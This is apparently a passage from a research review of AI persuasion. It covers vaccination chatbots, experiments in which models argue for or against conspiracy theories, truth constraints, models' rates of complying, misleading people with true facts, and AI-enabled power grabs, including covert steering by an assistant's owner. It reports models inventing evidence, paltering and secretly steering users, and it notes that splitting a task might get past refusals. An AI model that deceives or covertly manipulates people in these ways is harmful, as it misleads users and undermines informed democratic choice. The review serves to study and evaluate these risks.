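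*A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* gives firmer support from a randomised trial of 374 people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong. The vaccine protects against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia. One group received four monthly tailored messages from a chatbot that could also answer questions immediately. The other received standard content from a chatbot that could not answer questions. Significantly more people in the first group got the vaccine. The comparison is stronger than the one in the Chinese schools because the control group also used a chatbot. But the first group received both tailored messages and answers, so the trial can't show which made the difference.

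Other trials tested motivational interviewing, a counselling method that uses open questions to help people find their own reasons to change. *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent* describes a 2025 experiment with 180 American parents who had doubts about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. After a short briefing and an interview with an AI, parents' intention to vaccinate was about 1 point higher on a scale from 1 to 7 (about 17 points on a scale from 0 to 100) than that of a control group who learned about car seats. The effect was about the same size in a separate follow-up sample of 66 people. The control group read nothing about the vaccine, so the briefing could account for much of the effect.

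The advantage was less clear when the control group also received vaccine information. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, studied 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. One group took a five-week online course, about an hour a week, with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing. The other received weekly links to government web pages. The course made people feel readier to get vaccinated, by 0.52 standard deviations, but it did not reduce hesitancy, the trial's main outcome, significantly more than the links did. People taking the course completed 76% of the required sessions, compared with 89% in the group that received links.

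Before-and-after studies are harder to interpret. In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, students' misconceptions about flu vaccination fell by 0.56 standard deviations after they talked with ChatGPT. That comparison doesn't show whether a web page would have corrected as many.

### How much would a restriction on persuasion cost?

In the GPT-4 Turbo trial, the chatbot raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 8 to 10 points, but the brochure achieved most of that gain. If a rule stopped chatbots from arguing for vaccination but left official information online, parents who read the brochure instead would lose about 2 points of that gain on average, and perhaps nothing. Sehgal and colleagues' results suggest these parents might even be slightly better off six weeks later.

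This affects the Misuse-Use Tradeoff that Anderljung and Hazell describe. A restriction loses only the benefit a chatbot adds beyond the information people would otherwise get. That added benefit looks small for HPV vaccination. The harm from misuse should also include only what the chatbot adds, because propagandists can use leaflets without it.

The main objection is that people in these trials had to read the leaflet. Neil Sehgal, the first author of the three-country trial, doubts that every hesitant parent would choose to spend three minutes on a CDC web page. Parents in that trial spent longer with the chatbots than with the text. In the Chinese schools, at least 81% of the parents offered the chatbot used it, although they had volunteered for the study and received regular reminders. If far more people would open a chatbot than a leaflet, a restriction could do much more harm than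 the trials suggest.

To settle this, researchers would have to offer some parents a chatbot and others a leaflet, let parents in both groups ignore the material, send everyone the same reminders, and check vaccination records. Maryland Today's *UMD Researchers Will Use AI to Help Boost HPV Vaccine Confidence* describes plans for two trials of a new HPV chatbot. One will compare it online with a CDC pamphlet, and the other will take place in Baltimore clinics, where parents are much closer to an appointment.

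Official information is also only useful if it is accurate and people trust it. TechTarget's *As vaccine hesitancy grows, can AI chatbots provide public health info?* cites low trust in American public health leaders as a reason to consider chatbots, and treats the chatbots' equal performance in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues as encouraging. But a government chatbot can be inaccurate too. The physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions on vaccines, autism and other health topics to the US government's chatbot and reports, in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, that it got some right and some wrong.

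Trust in the organisation behind a chatbot matters too. Leesa Lin, one of the researchers on the Chinese trial, told DW that parents found the chatbot particularly trustworthy when credible health institutions introduced it. A chatbot from an agency parents distrust may therefore persuade them no better than that agency's leaflets.

### Does a health chatbot need to persuade?

The chatbots in the Chinese schools and the Hong Kong flu study mainly answered questions, and the pneumococcal chatbot combined answers with tailored messages. In all three studies, more people booked or received a vaccine. The two HPV chatbots instructed to persuade raised vaccination intentions, but only one of their trials reported on vaccination, and it found no increase. These results favour chatbots that answer questions, but the studies also differed in country, vaccine, cost and reminders. No study compared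 a persuading chatbot with an answering one among the same people.

The closest direct test comes from the conspiracy research, where a model told to inform people reduced belief about as much as one told to persuade them. Vaccination may work differently, but there is no obvious reason a parent worried about side effects would need persuasion more than a clear answer.

The answering chatbots still favoured vaccination. Hou and colleagues built theirs to increase it, with a database that included the vaccine's benefits and rebuttals of rumours. A parent who asks whether the vaccine is safe and gets an accurate, well-supported answer may well change their mind, which is rational persuasion even if no one told the model to persuade. But such a chatbot lets the parent decide what to discuss and when to stop.

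Better information may not lead many more people to vaccinate, whoever supplies it. Sehgal and colleagues cite a review of 88 randomised trials in which providing information and correcting misinformation had no detectable effect on vaccination rates. Wang and colleagues cite a more favourable review, in which written messages increased flu vaccination by 16% compared with no intervention. Since the evidence is mixed even for ordinary leaflets, it is less surprising that a three-minute chat did not increase vaccination.

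Alison Buttenheim, another author of the three-country trial, says that "vaccination is more than a communication problem", since parents also need time, money and access to a doctor. Her team now wants to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. A health agency could offer all three services without a model that is especially good at argument.

A rule that also stopped chatbots from answering health questions would do far more harm than one that only stopped them from campaigning for vaccination. According to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*, nearly one in three Americans already turns to AI for health information and advice. If developers responded to a restriction by making their models evasive about vaccines, those people might not get direct answers to their vaccine questions.

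## Can the same models spread false beliefs just as well?

GPT-4o can raise undecided people's belief in a conspiracy theory about as much as it can lower it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed this in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. They also found that "bunking", their term for arguing for a conspiracy theory, became much weaker when the prompt required accurate claims. One newer model usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when they told it to argue in favour.

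### Why the participants were undecided

The 2024 debunking study recruited people who already believed a conspiracy theory. They had plenty of room to become less convinced but little to become more convinced, which would make them unsuitable for testing bunking. Comparing bunking among sceptics with debunking among believers would not have isolated the effect of the argument, because the two groups differ in many other ways. People who are unsure can move either way, and the researchers could randomly assign each of them to bunking or debunking.

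Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and explained why they partly believed and partly doubted it. An AI classifier rejected answers that showed firm belief or disbelief, and participants could then try once more. Only people who then rated the theory between 25 and 75 out of 100 went on to the conversation. They could send up to ten messages, and the typical conversation lasted five or six minutes in the first three experiments and almost ten in the fourth.

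This makes the comparison fair, but only for undecided people. The experiments don't show whether a chatbot could win over someone who firmly rejects a conspiracy theory or make a committed believer more extreme.

### The same model, arguing both ways

In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by almost 14 points after conversations promoting it ("bunking") and fell by about 12 after conversations debunking it, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversations had not covered also rose after bunking and fell after debunking.

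Bunking worked on old theories and on recent ones that affect how people behave. Belief in theories about COVID-19 rose by about 20 points after bunking and fell by about 17 after debunking. For the assassination of John F. Kennedy, both effects were about 14 points. Among the 56 people who chose a theory about rigged American elections, bunking raised belief by about 14 points, while debunking lowered it by about 6, which was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Other researchers also found election denial hard to correct, but this group is too small to show that false claims about elections have a special advantage over corrections.

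Results were similar in the second experiment, which tested standard GPT-4o, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, on 814 people. Belief rose by about 12 points after bunking and fell by about 13 after debunking. The standard model promoted conspiracy theories when instructed as readily as the altered one had, so anyone who could write a system prompt could have used it this way.

Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, both when the AI debunked a false belief and when it promoted one. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political identity, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference. If trust in AI makes people easier to persuade in both directions, a campaign to raise that trust would help both honest and dishonest persuaders.

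### Does the truth have any advantage?

In the first experiment, debunking produced large shifts in belief more often than bunking did, which the averages don't show. After debunking, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% after bunking. Bunking more often produced a small shift, as though it had persuaded people that the theory might be true, while debunking led a minority to abandon the theory almost completely. Part of this gap may come from the scale, because the average participant started at about 55, which left slightly more room to fall than to rise.

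False beliefs were also easy to reverse. After the bunking conversation, participants learned that the AI might have misled them and then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points and ended nearly 6 points below where it had started. In the fourth experiment, participants who had a debunking conversation also had a corrective one, and they kept their new doubts afterward.

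However, the correction came in ideal conditions. It followed within minutes, and the correcting AI could see the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. A propagandist's audience would usually get no correction, and anyone who tried to correct them would have to guess what they had been told. Because the researchers rightly corrected everyone they had misled, their experiments can't show how long a false belief would last if nobody challenged it.

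Debunking had its clearest advantage over bunking in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before the conversation and another after it, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the conspiracy fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After bunking, the share who would post in favour rose by only about 9 points with Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4 and by 4 with Gemini 3 Pro, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

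Among conversations in which the model did as instructed, debunking changed what people said they would post roughly three times as much as bunking did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, bunking would spread less from person to person than its effect on private belief implies. But participants only stated their intentions, and some may not have wanted to admit to researchers that they would spread a conspiracy theory. A belief can also do harm without anyone posting about it, for example if it leads a parent to refuse a vaccine.

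Nothing in participants' ratings of the AI suggested that they had noticed the deception. In the first experiment, they rated the bunking AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's (4.1 versus 3.8 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative and said it gave them more new information, but they rated the two as equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but it rose more after bunking. The standard GPT-4o produced the same pattern.

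One likely reason is that everyone had chosen a theory they found partly credible. The bunking AI confirmed their suspicions, while the debunking AI told them they were wrong. People may prefer a chatbot that misleads them in a direction they already lean, which matters for any plan that relies on users or the market to punish dishonest chatbots.

### When people know enough to resist

Research on questions with a definite answer helps explain why the truth fared no better on average. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked psychology students questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with GPT-4.5. In the first of four experiments, with 123 students, the last conversation was always about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always argued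 against the student's answer. Students adopted the model's answer 82% of the time when it was false and 76% when it was true, but the difference was not significant.

Experience with a wrong model protected students only partly. Some students had four conversations in which the model argued for the wrong answer, and learned after each one that it had been wrong. In the fifth conversation, the model still persuaded 61% of them. In a second experiment, students received no such feedback, and a consistently wrong model was about as persuasive as a consistently right one. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found an advantage for true answers only when people had been very confident of their own answer beforehand.

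Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, found an apparently much larger advantage for true claims. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to steer them toward either correct or wrong answers. People chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. But many would have answered correctly without help, so the gap overstates how much more persuasive the truth was. Claude's lead over paid human persuaders was also larger when it argued for wrong answers (10 percentage points) than for correct ones (3.5 points).

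Prior knowledge could explain both results. Quiz takers who half remember a fact can weigh that against a false argument. Few people know enough about aircraft exhaust or the ballistics of the Kennedy assassination to do the same, and the conspiracy experiments selected people who were unsure.

### How a truth constraint works

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues used standard GPT-4o again but added a truth constraint to the prompt. They removed the permission to invent evidence and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments". Bunking now raised belief by only about 4.6 points, while debunking still lowered it by about 11, which was statistically equivalent to its effect in the earlier experiments.

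The constraint weakened bunking partly because the model did not argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of the bunking conversations. It often began to set out the facts as instructed and ended up arguing against the theory because the facts contradicted it. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, about as much as after deliberate debunking.

In the other 85% of conversations, the model argued for the conspiracy but could no longer use invented documents and test results. These conversations had 64% of the effect that bunking had in the second experiment.

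Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction mainly to the conversations in which the model changed sides. Based on their figures, the loss of invented evidence seems to have mattered at least as much. If the model had argued for the conspiracy every time, with 64% of its former effect, belief would have risen by nearly 8 points instead of 12. The conversations in which it changed sides account for the rest of the reduction, from nearly 8 points to 4.6.

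The truth constraint does well on the targetedness ratio that Anderljung and Hazell propose. It cut the effect of bunking by about 60%, while the effect of debunking fell from about 13 points to 11, or about 15%. The ratio of the two cuts is about 4 if the drop in debunking was real, and far higher if it was due to chance.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The researchers preregistered the other experiments but not the third, so they treat its results as exploratory. They also compared it with experiments on different people, who were older on average (59, against 48 in the third). Age did not predict how much people's beliefs changed, so it probably doesn't explain the result.

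A more practical weakness is that the constraint was part of the system prompt, which the operator writes. An honest health agency could include it, but a propagandist would leave it out. Costello and colleagues present the prompt as a proof of concept, not as a defence against determined misuse. To restrain a dishonest operator, the developer would have to train the constraint into the model.

### Some models refuse and others comply

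The fourth experiment suggests that such training is possible. It used the prompts that allowed invented evidence, with no truth constraint, and randomly assigned participants to one of four models with the developers' normal safeguards. (Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro partway through.)

| Model told to promote a conspiracy theory | Conversations in which it did so | Supporting claims rated false | Average change in belief (points) |
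|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%. People assigned to these conversations came away believing the theory less. The other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when instructed to debunk, but when instructed to promote a theory, all three raised belief by more than GPT-4o had, though they also wrote about twice as many words per conversation.

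OpenAI's earlier model had complied readily, so a developer can change this behaviour between generations. The experiment doesn't show what OpenAI changed, or whether it was targeting conspiracy theories in particular. GPT-5.2's result is also specific to this prompt, and an operator might have succeeded by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces or disguising its purpose.

A model that refuses one kind of harmful persuasion may comply with another. FAR.AI, a research organisation whose staff also worked on the conspiracy experiments, tested whether recent models would argue for actions such as joining a violent movement. Its report, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), found that GPT and Claude models almost never complied on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore probably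 willing to promote conspiracy theories because Anthropic's safeguards covered radicalisation and child abuse but not arguments the company considered less serious, such as those about chemtrails.

Open-weight models also comply. In a student project in early 2026, Mutalib Begmuratov gave four of them 100 statements promoting conspiracy theories, and they tried to persuade the user in 85% to 100% of cases. He did not measure whether anyone believed them. But an operator who downloads such a model would have little need to remove its safeguards before using it for bunking.

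Developers have released several newer models since the fourth experiment and published tests of related behaviour. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than Claude Opus 4.8 in extended conversations about election integrity. But it also reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Neither result shows how these models would respond to the bunking prompt, because a question about voting rules or a plainly harmful request is a different test from a sustained instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory.

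Anthropic found that both models handled harmful requests better on its own website, where the company's system prompt adds safety instructions. Operators who build chatbots on a model write their own system prompt instead, as the researchers did. Tests of a company's consumer chatbot may therefore make a model look safer than it would be when used by someone planning to mislead people.

### Misleading people with true statements

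A model constrained to true statements can still use them to mislead, which is probably why GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories under this constraint. According to Costello and colleagues, a model can do this by stressing suspicious facts, leaving out the context that explains them, or putting two true claims side by side so that they seem to imply a third.

A model could, for example, truthfully say that a US House committee concluded in 1979 that President Kennedy was probably killed in a conspiracy, but leave out that a National Academy of Sciences panel later rejected the sound recording on which that conclusion largely rested. A fact-checker who examined the statement about the committee would have to rate it true.

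Even models permitted to lie relied heavily on the truth. In the first experiment, the automated fact-check rated only 26.5% of the altered GPT-4o's pro-conspiracy claims as false. Costello and colleagues then looked at the quarter of bunking conversations with the most accurate claims. Belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the average for all bunking conversations. In the third experiment, with the truth constraint, it rose by 5.1.

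The four-model experiment also suggests that lying adds little to persuasion. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was less than half that of Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, yet Claude raised belief at least as much. The models differ in too many ways for this to prove that lying adds nothing. But Hackenburg and colleagues also report a comparison on political issues in which a higher share of inaccurate claims did not significantly increase persuasion.

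True but misleading material can do more damage than lies even without AI, partly because nothing stops it from spreading. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes research on Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false discouraged each viewer more, but far more people saw unflagged posts, such as a news story about a healthy young person who died after a vaccination. Taking views into account, the unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines lowered intention to vaccinate by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, and the flagged ones by 0.05.

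Many of those stories came from respectable news outlets, which may not have meant to discourage anyone. An AI could produce the same effect deliberately by choosing the true story most likely to worry the person it is talking to.

Paltering is difficult to police because the model misleads by leaving facts out. A checker would have to judge the argument as a whole and know which missing facts would have changed the listener's mind. GPT-5.2 gives some grounds for optimism, since it usually refused to support the false conclusion at all. Such refusals go further than a rule about individual claims, but they require the model to judge which conclusion is false.

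### Disputed facts and questions of value

Conspiracy theories are an easy case. David Rand, one of the researchers, told The Wall Street Journal that they are "particularly vulnerable to evidence" because most are highly implausible. Having to stick to the facts about chemtrails or the moon landings pushed GPT-4o towards the right answer.

On many political questions, the facts would not favor either side so strongly. Economists disagree, for example, about how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate. A model told to use only accurate claims could cite studies that found large losses or studies that found almost none. It could argue the side it was given without switching sides or inventing anything, so both ways the constraint weakened bunking would largely disappear. The experiments did not test this, but a truth constraint probably can't do much better than it did on conspiracy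 theories.

Even the conspiracy experiments included a still-disputed theory, that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory. A model trained to reject every claim that resembles a conspiracy theory might have talked people out of considering it, and would have been convincing because participants could not tell good evidence from bad.

*Truthful AI* (2021), an early proposal for standards of honesty in AI systems, warns that any body enforcing such standards will make mistakes, because nobody knows everything that is true. A government could also take control of that body and use it for propaganda or censorship, or its rulings could become an official version of the truth that nobody can correct. The proposal therefore favours rules against egregious falsehoods only. AI systems would remain free to put forward unusual theories, and the rules would not apply to what people say.

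A narrow rule of this kind would catch a model that invents laboratory reports about chemtrails but miss most paltering. A wider rule could cover misleading arguments as well as false claims, but someone would have to decide which conclusions the evidence supports. On a contested question, that person would gain much of the power that the rule was meant to keep from propagandists. Regulators could avoid this by governing how a model argues instead of what it concludes, for instance by requiring that it be trained to present the strongest evidence against its position without being asked. This should do little to weaken a debunker's case, because there is seldom much good evidence for claims such as the moon landing having been a hoax, but it would weaken a political campaigner's case considerably more.

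Accuracy settles even less when people disagree about values. Two people can accept the same figures on immigration and still disagree about what a country owes newcomers. No fact-check could show that either is wrong, and a model required to be truthful could argue for whichever side its operator preferred.

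## How much could persuasive AI help someone take or keep power?

A campaign that sent a million voters a text from a persuasive chatbot would probably change the minds of a few hundred to a few thousand of them, because so few people reply. Chatbots now persuade people better than champion debaters do in written conversation, but they need people to engage with them. They are therefore most useful to those who already have an audience, such as a government or the owner of a widely used AI assistant.

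### Four routes to power

An election campaign could use chatbots to win votes by holding thousands of separate conversations at once. In a close race, it would need to persuade only a small share of voters.

Someone planning an illegal seizure of power could use persuasion to lower resistance. A coup fails if enough soldiers, officials and judges refuse to cooperate, or enough of the public comes out against it. Plotters might try to convince them that an election was stolen or that an emergency justifies suspending the constitution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group seize power, mainly by replacing the people whose cooperation coups have always needed. A leader whose AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials would have far fewer people to persuade. Persuasion would matter more before such systems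 were in place, while a coup still depended on people's cooperation.

An incumbent could use persuasive AI to stay in power without openly breaking the law. Governments have begun to offer their own chatbots, and one that helps people with taxes or benefits could also defend the government's record whenever someone complained.

Whoever controls a popular assistant could use it to influence its users' politics. The assistant would answer most questions normally but favor one side on political ones, and users would think it was neutral. The person in control might be the company's owner, an employee who secretly altered the model, or an official with power over the company.

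Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that even if every campaign had equal access to the best models, the companies that build them could favor some campaigns by deciding which positions a model will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion could also spread power more widely by helping small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals.

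### Better than champion debaters

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026) quotes the forecast in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* as a sign of how seriously the industry takes the risk.

Hackenburg and colleagues have since compared AI with expert human persuaders. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

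To find good human opponents, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they thought they could argue best, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

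| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours with a tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their own conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly. The 4.1-point lead comes from a separate estimate, on which the debaters had trailed by 6.0 points before coaching. When the researchers estimated each person's effect individually, no human scored above the AI average.

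Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The canvassers' firm had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

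Altman's forecast was right about persuasive skill, at least in written conversation between strangers. But an AI can beat every human persuader in a study and still fail to persuade most people. More than half of those who initially opposed a proposal did not end up supporting it, and most of the change in opinion had faded when the researchers contacted people again months later. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than obeying an unlawful order.

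Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI's advantage over strangers may not hold against people the audience already knows and trusts. This matters particularly in the coup scenario, where a chatbot would be competing with the officers, friends and family of a soldier deciding whether to fire on a crowd.

### Can a chatbot change someone's vote?

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters before three national elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,000 Americans explained their preference in writing. The researchers gave each explanation to a chatbot, which argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump for about six minutes.

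Likely Trump voters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. That was about four times the average effect of political adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved a little over 2 points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The effects were larger in Canada and Poland.

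A shift of 3.9 points doesn't mean 3.9% of people changed their vote. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 in favour of Harris will still vote for Trump. Votes change mainly among people who start near the middle, and few people do in presidential elections.

AI persuasion may matter more in less familiar contests, such as local elections, party primaries and referendums, than in a presidential race. Scientific American reports that the largest shift in this research was among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Most voters would have known much less about that measure than about Trump or Harris. The quiz experiments also showed that people who are unsure of a fact are easier to talk out of it.

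David Rand, who worked on the study, told the magazine that the models arguing for right-leaning candidates, especially the pro-Trump model, made far more inaccurate claims. The pattern held across countries and models. A rule requiring truthful claims would therefore restrict some campaigns more than others, and the more restricted side would have grounds to call it partisan, even if the rule never mentioned a party.

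The advantage over adverts has held up with newer models. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign adverts. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

But the saving is smaller once campaigns pay to reach voters. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and others that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods. The chatbot conversation costs very little, so most of the $48 to $75 presumably goes on getting someone to take part. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

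### Eight weeks of quiet steering

A popular assistant already has an audience. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes an experiment in which a few exchanges with a biased model shifted people's political opinions. One of the researchers asked what would happen "when people interact with them for years".

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, followed people long enough to begin to answer that. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used the same chatbot without the secret instruction. The third also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

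Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla converts these to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy. He concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they assign people to a kind of conversation that a chatbot can't force on its users.

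The result is reassuring about assistants that steer users only when a topic comes up. Most people may not discuss economic policy with a chatbot very often, so the result doesn't show that each hidden argument was weak. An assistant that brought up politics itself, or slanted its answers on many issues at once, might have a larger effect, though users would also be more likely to notice.

Covert steering works far better when people ask an AI for advice on a decision. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people asked an AI adviser about everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three worse ones. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised the share of people who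 preferred it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful.

People seldom have a fixed opinion about a fitness tracker before they ask, whereas Kalla's participants already had a view and his chatbot argued against it. People also come to some political questions without a fixed opinion. A voter who asks an assistant to explain five candidates for a county judgeship may have no opinion about any of them, and would have little chance of spotting a slanted answer. Neither experiment tested that case.

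### Where are the effects in real elections?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, the American midterm elections of November 2026 should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, and about 90% of that came from Republicans, who lost badly. He also reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing that the polls partly missed, so Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. The covert influence operations that OpenAI has exposed have also mostly failed to find real audiences.

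His explanation is that experiments make persuasion easy. Participants have agreed to pay attention, whereas a real canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Participants also treat the AI as a trustworthy source and may not hold their views strongly.

The adverts are weak evidence for this. An AI-generated advert, like any other advert, plays to everyone in the same form and can't respond to objections. In the British experiments, responding to objections is what made conversation more persuasive than a written message. If AI adverts failed, the reason may be that political adverts never worked very well and AI only made them cheaper to produce. The Republican defeat doesn't show that the adverts failed, because nobody knows how the party would have done without them.

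The polling error is also weak evidence about the effect of chatbot conversations. Polls can miss for many reasons, such as who answers them and who turns out to vote. Persuasion that happened in September would already have appeared in the October polls, so only a very late effect could have caused an error. Any effect from chatbots would also have been too small to see. If they changed one vote in a thousand, a four-point polling error would hide it.

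Tadepalli's evidence about text messages is better because it concerns actual conversations between voters and chatbots. Campaigns in the midterms used AI to answer people who replied to a text. These systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, although many record what voters care about and only some try to change their minds. Tadepalli cites one campaign's figures from CBS, which show that 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbot and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more.

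### A worked example: texting a million people

Combining these figures with Kalla's result gives an estimate of how many minds such a campaign might change. The estimate is only an illustration, because the sources measured different people and different things.

Suppose a campaign texts a million people and 1.7% reply. If 10% to 20% of those 17,000 people stay, the campaign has between 1,700 and 3,400 real conversations. If 21 in every 100 of the people who stay change their answer, as happened after Kalla's open conversation, the campaign has persuaded about 360 to 710 people, fewer than one in a thousand of those it texted.

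All three inputs are doubtful. The reply rate comes from a single campaign. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that sells AI texting, puts it at 5% to 10%, with 10% to 20% of those people exchanging ten or more texts. He has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and his firm's totals suggest a lower rate. It had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Some people probably received several texts, so the rate per person would be higher. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), summarises a feature in *Science* which reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

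Counting only people who stayed for an hour is too strict. The conversations in the *Nature* study lasted about six minutes, and those with the AIs that competed against champion debaters lasted a median of 14 minutes. Some voters who left sooner may also have changed their minds.

The figure of 21 in 100 is probably too high for a campaign. It comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, and it concerns one economic policy. Choosing a candidate involves party loyalty, and the effect on candidate preference in the United States was much smaller, at 3.9 points. That shift can't be converted directly into votes, but the table includes a case in which 4 people in 100 switch, to show how much the result depends on the share who switch.

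| Assumptions for a million people texted | Conversations | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% reply, 10–20% of them stay, 21 in 100 shift | 1,700–3,400 | 360–710 |
| As above, but everyone who replies has a full conversation | 17,000 | 3,600 |
| As in the first row, but 4 in 100 shift | 1,700–3,400 | 70–140 |
| Santalucia's rates: 5–10% reply, 10–20% of them stay, 21 in 100 shift | 5,000–20,000 | 1,050–4,200 |

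Even the highest estimate is below half a percent of the people texted. Some of those persuaded would not vote, and others would go back to their old view before election day. Only about a third of the shift in the *Nature* study remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

Very small margins sometimes decide elections. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But a campaign can't know in advance which race will be that close, and its opponents can buy the same AI persuasion service.

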